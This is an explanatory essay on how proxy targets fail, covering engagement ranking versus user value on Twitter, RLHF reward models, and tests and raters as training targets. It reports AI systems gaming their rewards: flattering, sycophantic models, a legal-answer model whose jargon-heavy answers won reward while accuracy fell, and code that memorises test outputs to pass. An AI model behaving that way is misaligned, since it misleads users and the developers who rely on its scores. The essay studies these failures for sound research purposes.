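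Training can do more damage than picking among answers, because it changes which answers the system writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that training may lead a system to produce answers that were rare or absent in the data used to build the proxy. The proxy's accuracy on the old answers doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate on the new ones. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots, cites a similar result from Fluri and colleagues (2025), who found that a proxy with a low prediction error can still lead to poor behaviour once a system maximises it.

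### How much a user values a post

Most recommender systems rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. But people also click out of curiosity and reply because they are angry. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) therefore treats a post's value to the user as a construct, V, that is either 1 or 0. It proposes ranking posts by P(V = 1 | behaviour), the probability that the user values a post given everything the user did with it.

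Nobody records V, so they needed an *anchor*, a signal whose relation to value they were willing to assume. On Twitter (now X), users could click "See less often" on a notification. Few did, but the researchers assumed that anyone who did placed no value on it. In a simplified version of their method, if A is a click on "See less often" and b is some other behaviour,

P(A | b) = P(A | V = 0) · P(V = 0 | b)

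Suppose 2 per cent of users who don't value a notification click "See less often", but only 0.5 per cent of users who reply to one do so. Then a quarter of replies came from users who didn't value the notification, so there is a 75 per cent chance that a user who replied did value it. The same calculation works for any behaviour, so this one rare signal is enough to estimate how strongly each of the common ones indicates value.

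The researchers applied the full method to three days of notifications, covering millions of users. A version that treated the behaviours as independent of one another, given value, produced negative probabilities for almost everything. In a later version, most behaviours seemed to be evidence against value, and the probability of value given a click was only 32 per cent. This happened because people usually opened a notification before deciding to see fewer like it, so opening looked like a sign of annoyance. After the researchers accounted for this connection, the probability of value was 65 per cent for a click, 84 per cent for following a link and 93 per cent for a reply.

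The researchers took this sensible order as evidence of validity, but they had revised the model after an earlier version gave an order that was not sensible, which weakens this evidence. They also had to assume that users valued none of the notifications sent at random and half of those chosen by an algorithm. They reasonably left out engagement figures, since a measure meant to differ from engagement should not be judged by it, and suggested comparing the measure with users' survey answers.

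Later evidence casts doubt on the figure for replies. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values that 715 American users reported, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking algorithm promoted. Users' likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Yet X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

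Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to posts they object to and are then shown more of them, though they have not tested this causally. Their construct also differs from the earlier one, since someone may value being told about an argument they disagree with. But angry replies could bias the anchor method too, because if people would rather argue than click "See less often", the method will count their anger as value.

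### Ranking by what users say they want

A company could also ask users directly. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the tweets in random order and said how each made them feel, whether it attacked their political opponents, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

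The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of about twenty. The table compares both rankings with the most-recent feed, in standard deviations. The figures for the third feed come from a longer version of the paper (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

| Outcome | Ranked by engagement | Ranked by stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 |
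| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 | +0.79 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site. The ranking therefore increased something close to its target, even though people wanted the political tweets it selected less than they wanted the most recent ones.

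The researchers used the same answers to build the feed and to grade it, so the gains of 1.11 and 0.79 are not evidence for the alternative. The reductions in anger and hostility are more informative, but hostility fell almost entirely because attacks on the reader's own side were removed. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so asking people what they want can produce a feed that is calmer but also more one-sided.

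Many tweets had tied scores. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without political hostility reduced hostility to 0.25 standard deviations below its level in the most-recent feed, without reducing users' stated preference for the tweets. But nobody used either of these feeds, and the study covered one moment in time. If a platform ranked by stated preference for a year, authors would learn what that ranking promotes, just as they can learn to write angry posts for an engagement-based ranking.

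### A rater's choice as the target

Developers of language models also ask raters to pick the better of two answers to a question. The developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *RewardBench 2* that developers usually fit these scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Guo and colleagues used for people's comparisons of targets. Under this model, the larger the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely a rater is to pick the higher-scoring one.

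In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which answers raters will choose. The target variable is the rater's choice, the construct is the quality of the answer, and held-out accuracy is the share of new choices that the reward model predicts correctly. The developers then train a language model to write answers with high reward-model scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

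*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually make answers worse, as judged by a better reward model, even as the imperfect model's scores may keep rising. Recent studies give limited support to the idea that a more accurate reward model produces a better language model.

Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models on picking the one good answer out of four. Accuracy on this test predicted well how a reward model performed at selecting the best of several finished answers, but it predicted training results less reliably. A high-scoring reward model could give poor results in training if it came from a different family of language models than the model being trained.

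Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used 13 reward models to train each of four language models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in answers stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They measured improvement with a separate reward model, though the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the answers. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 on one benchmark, but its reward models all had accuracies between 73 and 76 per cent, a narrow range that makes any relationship hard to detect. A score that also checked the reward model's reasons for its choice had a correlation of 0.95 with the results.

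A reward model's accuracy on a test can predict the results of training with it when the test fits the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train a language model. Their accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the results, while accuracy on a benchmark about cultural knowledge explained more than 60 per cent. A developer who relies on held-out accuracy therefore has to show that the held-out questions measure what matters for the intended use.

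Shang and colleagues also explain why a reward's accuracy is a crude guide to how well training on it will work. A wrong score does little harm if the language model almost never writes the answer in question, and some wrong scores even help. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start, training on the true rewards got stuck on it for a long time, while training on a false reward of −1 for that answer led straight to the best one. The more accurate target was therefore worse to train on, which supports judging a target by its consequences.

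### When approval rises and correctness does not

A reward model can also predict raters' choices accurately when the raters are wrong. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). A reward model that learns this preference will predict raters' choices better, but a language model trained on its scores may become *sycophantic*, agreeing with users when they are mistaken. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because the model had become excessively flattering.

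Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight preference can have a large effect. In an idealised form of RLHF, the chance of each answer y after training is

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) · exp(β · r(y))

where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. With β = 1, it will agree 40 per cent of the time, and with β = 3, 83 per cent. Nothing about the raters has changed between those two figures.

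Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(β · r) among the original model's answers, where r is the reward score and β is the strength of training. Under weak training, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make sycophancy rise even if corrections score higher on average, so a test of average scores could miss the problem. The effect is small if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs. They also derive a penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible.

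A model trained to maximise a target can become much less accurate as the target rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer legal questions by maximising a proxy reward. Early in training, the reward on the training questions rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and got only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers were on average 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. This made them look more like a lawyer's work, and someone who could not check the law would probably have trusted them more.

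### What a rater's choice contains

Developers could try to improve the ratings themselves. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* treats human labelling as measurement and distinguishes several reasons why two labels may differ. These reasons suggest different remedies for preference ratings.

| Source of variation | Example in preference ratings | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the item | The question is ambiguous | Clarify the question or the instructions |
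| A rater's bias | One rater always picks the longer answer | Estimate the bias and correct for it |
| Momentary error | A tired rater clicks the wrong button | Ask again, or average more raters |
| Real disagreement | One rater wants bluntness and another wants tact | Keep the ratings separate |

The paper tested the framework on a different task, in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs of sentences. When the majority's label was treated as correct, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. Two months later, the same people reviewed the labels without knowing who had given them. When each person's own later judgement was used as the standard instead, ambiguity slightly lowered the odds of an error, and most of the variation was between people. Many of the labels that differed from the majority's were readings that the people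 who gave them still accepted.

The study included only four people, so it is weak evidence of how much raters differ in general. Still, it gives developers a reason to check whether raters differ before averaging their choices. If half of users want blunt answers and half want tactful ones, a reward model trained on the pooled choices may satisfy neither group, however accurately it predicts the average.

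Comparing raters with one another, or with their own later judgements, cannot reveal a bias they all share, such as a preference for answers that agree with them. Developers have to check the answers against facts to detect that kind of bias.

### Targets that a machine can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program that runs software against a set of tests or compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Such a target is extremely reliable, since the same code will nearly always pass or fail the same tests, and flattery does not affect the result.

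Its usual weakness is deficiency. Shang and colleagues describe the tests used to score code as "inherently incomplete", and note that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and are sometimes wrong because the final answer is parsed incorrectly. Suppose three tests check a program that is meant to sort lists. A program that stores the three correct outputs will pass every test but cannot sort any other list. Few people would submit such a program, so passing the tests might be a fair measure of human programmers' work, but it is a much worse target for a system that tries millions of programs and keeps whatever passes.

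The gap between the target and the construct is smaller in some fields than others. A proof checker examines every step, so a proof that passes is correct, and people only have to check that they stated the right theorem. Software is harder because users also want it to be secure and easy to change, and few test suites cover all of that. A rater might notice code that is insecure or hard to change, so a rater's approval can cover more of the construct than a test does, even if it is less reliable.

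Giving partial credit does not always solve the problem either. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When each instruction earned half a point and one was much easier, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both instructions could teach it to follow both. In other cases partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so developers have to try both kinds of reward.

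### Whether developers can repair a target as they go

Someone who puts performance first can reply that all these failures were discovered and that developers can fix them. On this view, a team should start with a workable target and revise it as failures appear, instead of spending months on validation that may still miss the problems that matter.

Revising the reward model works in some conditions. In a simple simulation in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model starts out accurate but becomes less so as training changes the system's behaviour, and true performance improves and then gets worse. Retraining the reward model on the new behaviour brought the system close to the best possible result in three rounds, while standard training stalled. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes adjusting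 the reward model throughout training. Retraining is less promising with real human feedback. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, it slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

The simulation's designers also knew the true reward, which developers do not, and could use it to correct the reward model. New choices from the same raters can correct a reward model's mistakes about what the raters like, but not the raters' liking for agreement, which the model may only learn more precisely.

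A team also needs a second measure to notice that a target has failed, as in the case of hospital costs. That measure was a survey for Twitter's feed and a set of correct answers for the legal model. A team therefore need not settle every question of validity before it starts, but it does need some independent check in place by then.

An organisation should check a target more thoroughly in advance if a failure would take a long time to show or would be hard to undo. A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot within days, although some users will already have acted on its advice. A hospital that gives programme places to the wrong patients may not find out for years, and by then it cannot give those places to the patients it missed.
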